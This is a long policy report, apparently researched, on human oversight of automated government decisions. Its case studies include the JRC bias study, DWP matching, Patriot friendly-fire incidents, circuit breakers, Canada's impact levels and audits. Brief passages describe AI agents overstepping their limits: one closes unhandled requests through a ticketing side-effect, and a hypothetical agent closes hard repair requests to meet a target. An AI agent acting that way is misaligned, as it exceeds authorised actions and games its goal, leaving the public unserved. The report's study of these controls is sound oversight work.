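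The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game of trust for money, and participants earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

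Of the participants, 460 decided alone. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 from a model that used both. The second model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the second model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

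Participants were equally likely to follow either model, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject software's advice, rather than automation bias.

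But the discriminatory model changed whom participants chose. Those who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory model favoured men. The discriminatory model also led participants to choose Italians less often. So a reviewer may reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias. The participants were not public officials and had only a modest sum at stake, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a benefits office.

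In interviews, some of the decision-makers said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. However, experience may not be enough to teach people when to override a recommendation. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations even when they were told how the algorithm worked. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

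Evidence from actual police forces and courts is mixed too. According to Green, police in London trusted a live facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, but in ways that have made outcomes worse. They often detain people whose scores supported release, and they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

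Wilson and colleagues summarise an analysis by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks, while people and AI did better together at creating things. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better alone, and working together helped when the person was better.

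This is a demanding comparison, because an official working with a system more accurate than she is can do worse than the system alone and still do better than she would by herself. The finding is still a concern for an agency that already has a good system, because the agency needs the official most when the system fails, and she may lower its accuracy the rest of the time.

### What an override rate can show

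Some regulators treat frequent disagreement as evidence that review is genuine. Green cites guidance from European data protection authorities and the UK Information Commissioner's Office, under which a decision may count as solely automated if the official agrees with the software too often. (What the law requires of such an official is a separate matter.)

An agency cannot tell from an override rate whether the overrides were right. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. Two officials each override 50 of them, so both have an override rate of 5 per cent. The first overrides only wrong decisions, leaving 50 errors. The second picks 50 at random and can expect to correct five wrong decisions and reverse 45 right ones, leaving 140 errors. To tell the two officials apart, the agency needs cases whose right answer it already knows, which it could mix in with the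 ordinary files.

Agents at the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) correct an unusually high share of the results from a medical matching tool. People who claim Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for those whose health limits their work, describe their conditions in their own words, and the software looks for the corresponding entry in the department's list. An agent uses the claim form to help decide who is eligible, according to *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, DWP's official record of the tool. According to slides from UKAuthority, the tool had processed 735,000 cases since July 2020 but was only 35 per cent accurate, so agents had to update the other 65 per cent by hand.

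The slides give examples of the wrong matches, including "Complex PTSD" with coma and "Torn rotator cuff (repair)" with termination of pregnancy. The tool used fuzzy matching, which looks for similar text and can pair unrelated conditions. Anyone can spot such an error quickly, without medical training, when the claimant's own words are next to the match. Even with so many corrections, the department estimated that the tool had saved 40,000 hours, or a little over three minutes per case. The slides propose improving the tool with a large language model. That would probably reduce the number of errors, but the remaining ones might be more plausible and therefore harder to catch.

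Big Brother Watch's *Unreliable AI usage by DWP* (2025), from a British civil liberties group, gives the same percentages for the tool's first version, which ran until 2024. The group warned that without people to correct the tool, thousands of claimants could have been wrongly declared ineligible. It also said the department acknowledges the risk that agents will blindly follow automated decisions. The department replies in The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits* that agents do not "simply accept the result".

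The correction rate supports the department on this point, because agents who accepted every result would have corrected nothing. But 65 per cent is the share of matches that agents changed, not the share of benefit decisions that would otherwise have been wrong. It also does not show how many errors agents missed. If the department calculated the tool's accuracy from its agents' corrections, every wrong match that an agent overlooked would count as correct.

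### Green's argument against relying on approval

Green divides the 41 policies he studied into three groups. Twenty restrict or attach conditions to decisions made solely by software, so they have the same loophole as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, although the evidence suggests that people often use it badly. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Green objects that many officials can already disagree, that explanations have not reliably helped them, and that people give more weight to whatever a system highlights without noticing.

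Green's more serious objection is that requiring human approval helps agencies introduce systems they should not use at all. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which is the effect that worried the court. He thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough and whether it belonged in sentencing.

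He also argues that human review lets an agency describe the same system in two ways. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers receive. When critics attacked the algorithm, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. Managers can take credit for buying the software when the results are good and blame the staff member who used it when the results are bad.

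Green does not want agencies to remove the officials and let the software run alone. He wants them to prove beforehand that a system is suitable. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, he would ban outright, because accurate surveillance may still be unjust. For the rest, an agency would have to consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

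| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides all or most cases | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it would have to test them together, not just the software. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then experiments with the officials who would use the system. The agency would then publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must report on a technology's intended use and effects, and the city council discusses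 the report in public before voting.

This procedure would have suited the Australian debt scheme well. Centrelink would have had to show, before it sent the first letter, that averaging annual income produced correct debts. Three months of tests would have delayed about 260,000 letters and done little harm. The wait is harder to justify if the existing process is so slow that people are already suffering.

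Public approval can also give false reassurance. Councillors are not obviously better than caseworkers at judging an algorithm, and a vote in favour would make a flawed system look legitimate, which is Green's own objection to human review. Software also changes after the vote, and a council cannot debate every update. Even so, a vote makes it harder for the leaders who chose a system to blame their staff.

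### When review catches errors

The best evidence against Green's pessimism is a study he cites himself, in which De-Arteaga and others found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the risk tool's errors, even though the county makes overrides cumbersome. The staff may have information about a particular family that the tool lacks. Green contrasts this result with a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse, so the Allegheny study shows that useful review is possible but not that it is common.

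The DWP's agents, too, had something to compare with the software's output, since they could read what the claimant had written. An officer who receives only a face match has nothing to compare it with.

An agency can ask officials to make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion, so that they can compare the two. Green accepts that this can improve the joint results of people and algorithms. An official who has already written down her own view will notice if the software's suggestion differs, and has to look for the reason. Selten and colleagues' finding suggests that she may still stick to a wrong first impression.

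A reviewer who decides a case before seeing the software's output takes nearly as long as one working without software. If the referee in Nevada had to reach her own view of the evidence before seeing the draft ruling, she would lose most of the time the software was meant to save. Agencies generally justify these systems by the staff time they save, but the most reliable forms of review use up much of that time.

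### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the person closest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that an operator who takes the blame may similarly protect the reputation of the technology and of those who chose it.

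Green describes a case of this kind from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief also blamed them, saying on television, "What failed was a horrible investigation." The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he and the companies had chosen to use it.

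The detective was partly to blame, because he could have looked for other evidence before making an arrest. The term fits better when an official could have done little differently. A reviewer with 30 seconds for each case cannot check a payslip, and if she approves only what she has checked, she will miss her target and may lose her job. Blaming her for a false debt would be unfair and would do little to prevent another, since her replacement would have no more time than she did.

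A decision log that contains only the approving official's name and the time she confirmed the decision identifies nobody else who may be responsible for it. The agency should also record how many cases she had that day, what evidence she could see and who set her target, so that a court or parliament can question the person who made careful review impossible.

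## Limits and automatic stops set in advance

When software decides more cases than anyone can read, a named official can decide in advance what it may do by itself, and answer for that choice. She then has to defend a handful of rules, such as the largest debt the software may raise, and has time to think about each one. She should sign the rules so that a court or parliament knows whom to question if they turn out badly.

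### What an official can fix beforehand

Suppose the invented benefits agency lets its software decide 10,000 claims a day. The official could choose from these instruments, none of which catches everything:

| Instrument | Example | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on subject | The software decides only claims from people with one employer | A wrong salary in that employer's records |
| Limit on severity | It may not cut a payment by more than $50 a week | A wrong cut of $50 for someone with no savings |
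| Limit on place | It runs in one region | Errors within that region |
| Limit on time | Permission lapses after six months | Errors within those six months |
| Cap on the rate | It refuses at most 500 claims a day | Errors among the 500 |
| Delay before effect | No payment ends until 30 days after the letter | Errors nobody notices in 30 days |
| Selective approval | An official must approve every refusal | A wrong grant that the claimant later has to repay |
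| Automatic stop | Refusals halt if they exceed a set share of the day's claims | Errors that leave the share unchanged |

Limiting where the software is used also makes it possible to compare regions with and without it. If refusals double only in the region using the software, the software is a likely cause.

Selective approval greatly reduces the work of review. If the software would grant 80 per cent of 10,000 daily claims, officials have to check only the other 2,000. At five minutes each, that takes 24 officials working seven hours, compared with 119 to check every claim. Checking refusals still has the weaknesses of case-by-case approval, but officials have more time for each case. "Adverse" needs a careful definition, since granting one person a weapons licence may harm somebody else.

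Rate caps and narrow permissions are especially useful for AI agents, which can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone looks. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends capping how often an agent can act and letting it only read and draft by default. A person should confirm any step that sends, spends, publishes or changes a record, unless the likely impact is low and the step is trivially easy to undo. Singapore's framework for agentic AI also concentrates on bounding what agents are permitted to do, according to GovInsider's *Is government ready for AI that acts, not just advises?*

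A written limit may not match what the software can do. In one of the Canadian guide's illustrative cases, staff intend an agent only to draft replies to the public, but certain actions in the ticketing system close a request automatically. During a surge in demand, the agent closes requests that nobody has dealt with. The guide's remedy is to remove the agent's ability to change a request's status, and to pause the agent if it tries, in case someone has overlooked a way around the limit.

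### Wrong decisions before a stop

As with the debt letters, the number of wrong decisions is the number of decisions per day multiplied by the error rate and by the number of days until the system halts. At 10,000 decisions a day with 1 per cent wrong, a system that runs for 90 days makes 9,000 wrong decisions. If it halts after one day, it makes 100. To make only 100 over 90 days by improving accuracy alone, the agency would have to cut the error rate to about 0.011 per cent, which few agencies could do. Many could check the system's results every day instead of every quarter.

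A delay before effect changes the sum. If each decision takes effect 30 days after the software makes it, and the agency withdraws everything still pending when it halts the system, then:

wrong decisions that take effect = decisions per day × error rate × (days until the halt − 30)

The result is zero if the halt comes within 30 days and 6,000 if it comes after 90 days. The agency should therefore base the delay on how long errors usually take to surface. A two-week delay is of little use if complaints take two months to arrive.

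An automatic stop can halt a faulty system sooner, but it must be triggered by something the agency can measure, and the true error rate is usually unknown. Suppose the software decides 10,000 claims a day and normally refuses 20 per cent of them. If claims are independent, the daily number of refusals varies around 2,000 with a standard deviation of 40. A stop set at 2,120 refusals, three standard deviations above normal, would halt a healthy system about once in two years. Now suppose a bad update causes 100 extra refusals a day. The stop would have about a 31 per cent chance of triggering each day, so the fault would last a little over three days on average and wrongly refuse some 320 people. A lower threshold would catch the fault sooner but also halt a healthy system more often, which gives managers a reason to switch the stop off.

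This kind of stop detects change, so it would probably not have caught the fault in Australia's debt scheme, which averaged people's income from the start and had no earlier fault-free period for comparison. To catch it, the agency would have had to compare the scheme's debts with those that officers had calculated from real fortnightly earnings. A stop triggered by the number of refusals also misses a fault that refuses the wrong 2,000 people but leaves the total unchanged.

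The official must also decide what happens after the stop. Halting benefit payments could leave people without rent money, so the safer rule is to keep paying the last correct amount. The Canadian guide recommends keeping the off switch outside the agent's control and pausing any agent whose responsible owner leaves without a successor. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* calls for continuous monitoring of agents so that fallback measures start in time. Restarting should require a signature, because otherwise staff under pressure can restart the system each time it halts without anyone having to explain why the fault is gone.

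### Automated air defence

For some decisions, even one error is too many. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, recommend giving AI full authority over low-risk routine tasks and leaving high-risk ones, such as the use of autonomous weapons, to people. Air defence fits this scheme badly because the decision with the highest stakes must also be made the fastest. Armed forces therefore make most of that decision in advance. Engineers program the criteria a computer uses to classify an object as a missile. Commanders issue rules of engagement that define when a crew may fire, and planners assign routes and identification codes to friendly aircraft. The crew then has perhaps a minute to check whether the conditions are met.

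On 22 March 2003, as a British Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait, its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the criteria were very broad because they were based on the many types of these missiles available worldwide. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to threaten the coalition with.

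The other safeguards also failed. Aircraft carry a device that identifies them as friendly by answering a radio signal with a code. The Tornado's device had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, and the battery received no answer to its encrypted signal. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace and may have found the codes harder to obtain. Planners had also written the aircraft's return procedures without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

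The crew had obeyed the rules of engagement, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. Blaming them would make little sense, so the people who approved the criteria, the rules and the training should answer instead. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to the British Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. He was probably right, but an explanation with eight contributory factors makes it easy to divide responsibility so that nobody answers for the settings as a whole. If one commander had signed for the classification criteria, Parliament or Congress could at least have asked why the criteria covered missiles that Iraq was not expected to use.

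The Register (2004), a technology news site, reported that Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April 2003 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined this incident and another. The Patriots had mistaken one aircraft for an anti-radiation missile and the other for a ballistic missile. The board found that the Patriots' operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of war the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, the board estimated that friendly aircraft could have come into their view millions of times. Even a one-in-a-million error rate would then cause a few aircraft to be mistaken for missiles.

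Defenders of such systems can point to the nine real missiles, all of which Patriots engaged. The board counted eight as successful interceptions and the ninth as a probable success. None caused any damage or loss of life to coalition forces. Nobody could have tracked a ballistic missile and steered an interceptor into it by hand, so a rule against automated air defence would have exposed troops to all nine.

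That reply justifies the automation but not all of its settings. The Tornado met the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, and narrowing them would probably not have prevented any ballistic missile interceptions. The F/A-18 is a harder case, because stricter criteria for ballistic missiles might have let a real one through. The board called the missile defence a substantial success but still recommended more operator control and safe return corridors for aircraft. An army could also limit automatic fire to periods of heavy attack, but someone would have to define a heavy attack beforehand, and the crew would have to recognise one in time to change the mode.

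### Circuit breakers in the stock market

A stock exchange can stop all trading for five minutes, which is not an option when a missile is approaching. On 6 May 2010 US share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Trading programs had reacted to one another faster than people could follow. In a joint report that September, two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, counted more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60 per cent away from prices moments earlier, all of which the exchanges later cancelled.

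US markets already had circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, but the market as a whole had not fallen far enough to trigger them. From June 2010 regulators therefore introduced halts for individual shares. A price change of 10 per cent within five minutes stopped trading in a share for five minutes. Since 2013 exchanges have instead refused trades outside a moving price band, which for most large shares is 5 per cent either side of the average over the previous five minutes. If trading cannot return to the band within 15 seconds, it pauses for five minutes. The thresholds for the whole market changed too:

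| Fall in the S&P 500 share index since the previous day's close | Halt |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15 minutes |
| 13% | 15 minutes |
| 20% | Rest of the day |

Late in the afternoon, only the 20 per cent threshold still applies.

The best-known evidence that pauses work comes from the crash itself. An automatic safeguard on the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. This suggests that the pause helped, but it was a single event, and nobody can know what the price would have done without it. In March 2020 the 7 per cent rule halted the whole US market on four days. The index never fell by 13 per cent, but on three of those days it closed below the level at which the halt had begun, so many people evidently still wanted to sell after having time to think.

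Badly chosen thresholds can make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day if it fell 7 per cent. The market reached both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Traders who expected a halt apparently hurried to sell before it came. On one day in August 2015, trading in individual US shares and funds was paused nearly 1,300 times, and funds whose component shares were not trading became hard to price.

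Circuit breakers are still a good model for government in that their thresholds are public beforehand and the exchange halts trading firms' programs without the firms' consent. An agency that monitors its own software against a threshold only its managers know can quietly raise that threshold when a halt would be embarrassing.

In other respects, benefits decisions differ a good deal from share trades. A share has a public price that changes by the second, whereas a wrong refusal may look like a correct one for months. A circuit breaker reacts to sudden movement, so it would not catch a share that had been overpriced for years, and a stop on refusals would likewise miss a steady fault. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades of 2010 because both parties and the price were on record, but a family that has moved out of its home after losing a benefit cannot easily undo the move.

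### Canada's impact levels

A market index can trigger the same trading halt for everyone, but government decisions vary too much in their stakes for a single threshold. Canada's federal government therefore sorts automated systems into four impact levels before they go into use. Its directive on automated decision-making sets out these levels and was last amended on 24 June 2025, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers software that supports decisions as well as software that makes them. This means a department cannot avoid the directive by having an official make the final decision.

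Departments find their level by completing a questionnaire. In the current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points. The percentage of these points that a system scores determines its level:

| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
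| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

The level determines what the department must do. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, software could decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Level I decisions typically had brief, reversible effects, while Level IV decisions typically had permanent, irreversible ones. A Level III system needed approval from the head of the department, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the latest amendments, kept these rules and added approval by an assistant deputy minister, a senior official, for Levels I and II. It also proposed that departments document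 complaints and human overrides and use them to correct faults. In the current tool, the extent of human involvement still rises with the level.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures to reduce risk, such as consultation and audit trails. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of these points may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. Suppose a benefits system scores 88 of the 169 risk points, or 52 per cent, which is Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 74.8 points, or 44 per cent, which is Level II. If the human-involvement rules are as in the draft, the software may then decide alone. This is odd because, although the safeguards may well make errors rarer, losing a benefit is still just as serious for the claimant.

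The tool also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that hasn't found out how long the effects of its decisions last could therefore get a lower level than one that has. Requiring the highest-scoring option instead would give departments a reason to find out.

The definitions of the levels do not mention how many decisions a system makes. By the formula above, a system that makes ten decisions a day would take almost three years to do as much damage as one that makes 10,000 does in one day, yet both could be at Level II. The tool does suggest reviewing the assessment more often when service volumes are high, but a daily cap on decisions at each level, raised as evidence of accuracy accumulates, would address volume more directly. At Levels III and IV, a human makes the final decision, which brings back the shortage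 of reviewers that limits set in advance were supposed to relieve.

### Santoro's argument about objectives

Most of these limits govern what software may do in a case. An agentic system may also choose its own smaller goals. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that official discretion then moves into the system's objectives and design. By the time an official reviews a result, somebody has already decided how to weigh speed, cost and fairness against one another. He calls it an "oversight fallacy" to attach accountability to the visible results but not to those earlier choices.

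Santoro, a professor of management, illustrates this with an invented city that runs traffic, energy, waste collection, policing and budgets through one platform and lets it set its own intermediate goals. Investment gradually shifts to neighbourhoods that already do well. More police patrol areas with more recorded incidents. They record still more incidents there, and the platform counts these as confirmation of its predictions. No single decision is clearly wrong, and the software works as designed. Residents complain to elected politicians, who cannot fully explain how the platform weighed one goal against another.

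Santoro distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as failing to decide how much efficiency the city should give up for equality. Engineers can fix administrative errors, but preventing political ones requires political authorisation before the system runs, through limits on what it may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone and when it must pause. Santoro wants legislatures and regulators to set the basic limits, and city leaders and agencies to turn them into rules for particular uses. Companies would have to show that their systems comply with these rules before winning a contract.

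The difficulty is that legislators often leave goals vague. Suppose a law tells a city to repair its roads "efficiently and fairly". A day's work by a repair crew helps 1,000 drivers in the richer north or 600 in the poorer south, and the software multiplies the southern figure by a weight for fairness. With a weight of 1.5, the south scores 900 and every crew goes north. With a weight of 2, it scores 1,200 and every crew goes south. Both weights are arguably consistent with the law, so whoever types in the number decides where the crews go. (A real system would shift crews more gradually as the worst roads were repaired.)

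This supports Santoro's account of the problem. Vague wording is often the only wording a majority will accept, and it did less harm when many officials interpreted it case by case and could disagree, hear complaints and change their practice. Software needs a specific number before it starts, and it applies that number to the whole city. As governments hand more services to agents, as the United Arab Emirates plans to do, setting these numbers will decide more questions that legislators never agreed on.

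But it also weakens his remedy, because a council that votes for "efficiently and fairly" has not authorised a particular weight for either goal. His own example of a limit, that optimisation should not systematically disadvantage particular neighbourhoods, does not specify how large a disadvantage is acceptable or for how long. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI based automation*, argue that under EU law the legal basis for such a system must specify the system's capabilities in relative detail beforehand. By that standard, the council's wording would probably be too vague to serve as a legal basis for the software.

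Writing the weight into the law would satisfy the demand for detail, but few councillors would know what a weight of 1.5 means, and they would have to amend the law whenever conditions changed. They could more easily vote on results. The head of the roads department could show them where the crews would go under several weights. The council could then choose one, or set a minimum standard, such as a rule that no district may wait more than 20 per cent longer for a repair than the city average. Residents could check that rule without knowing the weight.

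If the council refuses to choose, the head of the department has to pick the weight, publish it under her own name and defend it. That lets politicians avoid the decision, but at least residents know whom to ask. Whoever chooses, the software must not be able to change the weight or replace the goal. Otherwise, an agent assigned to shorten waiting times might start closing requests for difficult repairs, and the system in use would no longer be the one the council voted on.

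## Sampling, audits and public registers

Someone still has to check whether the software stays within its limits, and how often it makes wrong decisions within them. Nobody can read 10,000 decisions a day, but officials can read a few hundred chosen at random and learn a good deal about the rest.

### How many cases to read

If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, a randomly chosen one is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, reviewers must make that last probability no larger than 0.05:

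n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The last column below assumes twenty officials who work seven hours a day and spend half an hour on each case.

| True error rate | Cases needed | Time for 20 officials |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | An hour and a half |
| 1% | 299 | About one day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About eleven days |

The formula does not include the total number of decisions. As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, 299 cases work as well for two million debt letters as for 20,000, so sampling can keep up with software that is too fast for case-by-case approval.

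If the officials find no errors in 299 cases, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. That could still mean almost 200 wrong letters in a week of 20,000. Measuring the error rate takes a larger sample than finding one error. If 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, a sample of 299 gives an estimate that is typically within 2.5 percentage points of the truth, and getting within one point takes about 1,800 cases.

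The formula also holds only if a reviewer recognises every error she reads. If she recognises only half of them, she needs 598 cases instead of 299 to have the same chance of finding one. In Australia's debt scheme, officers who checked only the arithmetic could have read every letter and found nothing wrong. If at least one debt in twenty was wrong, comparing 59 debts with people's fortnightly payslips would very probably have revealed an error within a day.

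The agency should not pick the cases itself. An outside body could draw them by rolling dice in public, as in the airport checkpoint example, from a complete list of decisions protected by a tamper-evident log.

### Errors in a small group

Random samples are poor at finding errors that fall mostly on a few people. Suppose 200 of 20,000 letters go to people who changed jobs during the year, 80 of those 200 are wrong, and every other letter is right. The overall error rate is 0.4 per cent. A random sample of 299 would contain about three letters to people who had changed jobs, and would have a 30 per cent chance of containing no wrong letters. Officials would need to sample 748 letters to be 95 per cent sure of finding a wrong letter.

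If reviewers drew from the 200 letters alone, six would be enough. In a stratified sample, they divide the cases into groups and draw a set number at random from each, taking more from groups where they suspect errors. They must then weight the results by the size of each group. If they read 30 letters to people who had changed jobs and 269 others, they might find 12 errors, which is 4 per cent of the letters they read, but the weighted estimate for all letters would be 0.4 per cent.

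To target a sample well, reviewers have to suspect the right group beforehand. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), a recommendation from the US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, warns that stratified samples may systematically miss some kinds of problems, and that targeted selection may miss problems nobody is looking for. It therefore suggests combining methods. An agency could spend two-thirds of its reviewing time on suspect groups and the rest on a random sample, which may turn up a group nobody had suspected.

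An agency's appeals are a misleading sample of its decisions, even though they are already at hand. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) explain why in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, the study behind the recommendation. People choose which decisions to appeal, often only those who were refused can appeal, and many people with good claims lack the money or a lawyer. If a benefits program wrongly granted claims, those decisions might never be appealed.

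### Quality review of veterans' appeals

The best evidence on whether such checks improve decisions concerns human judges. The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases in which the US government has refused a veteran's claim, usually for disability compensation. For nearly 15 years, it had a team of full-time attorneys review a random 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it.

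Because cases were selected for review at random, the reviewed cases should have otherwise resembled the rest. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using data on nearly 600,000 cases. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the Board's decisions were reversed.

The attorneys who checked the Board's decisions were competent, but the Board had them apply a very lenient standard. According to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from a Stanford research institute, the Board told Congress for more than a decade that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. The Board later raised its output from about 50,000 decisions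 a year to 85,000 and continued to report 94 per cent accuracy.

That three-quarters is not the error rate for all decisions, since veterans presumably appeal the weakest ones, and a court may send back a correct result because the judge explained it badly. The figure is still hard to reconcile with the attorneys' verdict on the same cases. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress. David Ames, who had run the review office, says it was wasting some of the Board's best attorneys on "an essentially arbitrary number".

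*VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a report by the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes further problems at the Board. The Board had no written procedure for calculating its accuracy rate and had lost data, so GAO could not verify the rate for two of the four years it examined. By then the court was sending back about 80 per cent of the decisions it reviewed, often because the Board had not explained its findings adequately. Board officials had not fully analysed why so many decisions were being sent back.

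An agency that samples its software's decisions would have the same reason to count errors leniently, because its reputation and perhaps its budget depend on the result. Someone outside the agency should therefore define what counts as an error and recheck some of the cases the agency's reviewers passed. Software is more promising than judges in one respect, because correcting a program changes how it handles all later cases, while a memo to a judge corrects only one draft.

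### What a state auditor examines

Auditors of an automated system look at more than a sample of its results. For the invented benefits agency, which flags applicants for late filings and changes of address, they would ask something like this:

| Subject | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the score for, and does the law allow it? | The signed decision to adopt it |
| Data | Are the recorded filing dates right? | A sample of records compared with postmarks |
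| Performance | How many serious errors does the score find, and how many does it miss? | Investigations of flagged applicants and of some unflagged ones |
| Error by group | Does it wrongly flag some groups more often than others? | Error counts for each group |
| Security | Who can change a weight or open a file? | Access lists and a log of changes |
| Responsibility | Who can stop the system, and who answers for the supplier's mistakes? | Contracts and a named official |

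Many agencies would struggle to answer the question on performance because they investigate only the people they flag. Agencies and auditors cannot know what the score misses unless the agencies also investigate a few unflagged applicants at random.

The Netherlands Court of Audit used a similar list in 2022 to examine nine algorithms in Dutch government. Three met all its basic requirements. The failings of the other six included weak control over how well an algorithm worked, possible bias and the risk of unauthorised access. The police, for instance, had not checked for bias in software that forecasts where crimes will happen. For a 2024 inventory, government organisations reported 433 AI systems to the Court. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of them.

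These audits mostly test whether an organisation has the right controls, but a system can have all of them and still make bad decisions. Amsterdam relied on the Court's framework, among several others, when it built a model to screen welfare applications.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam started designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers screened each welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. In more than half of these investigations the city found nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations.

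The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a readable type of model that adds up separate contributions from each characteristic it considers. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), staff trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. An advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates got the city to drop some variables, but opposed the project as a whole. In March 2022 the council called the model disproportionate because only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

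To test for bias, the city first had to decide what fair treatment meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigative newsroom's account of its own analysis, gives results for the original model that point in opposite directions:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
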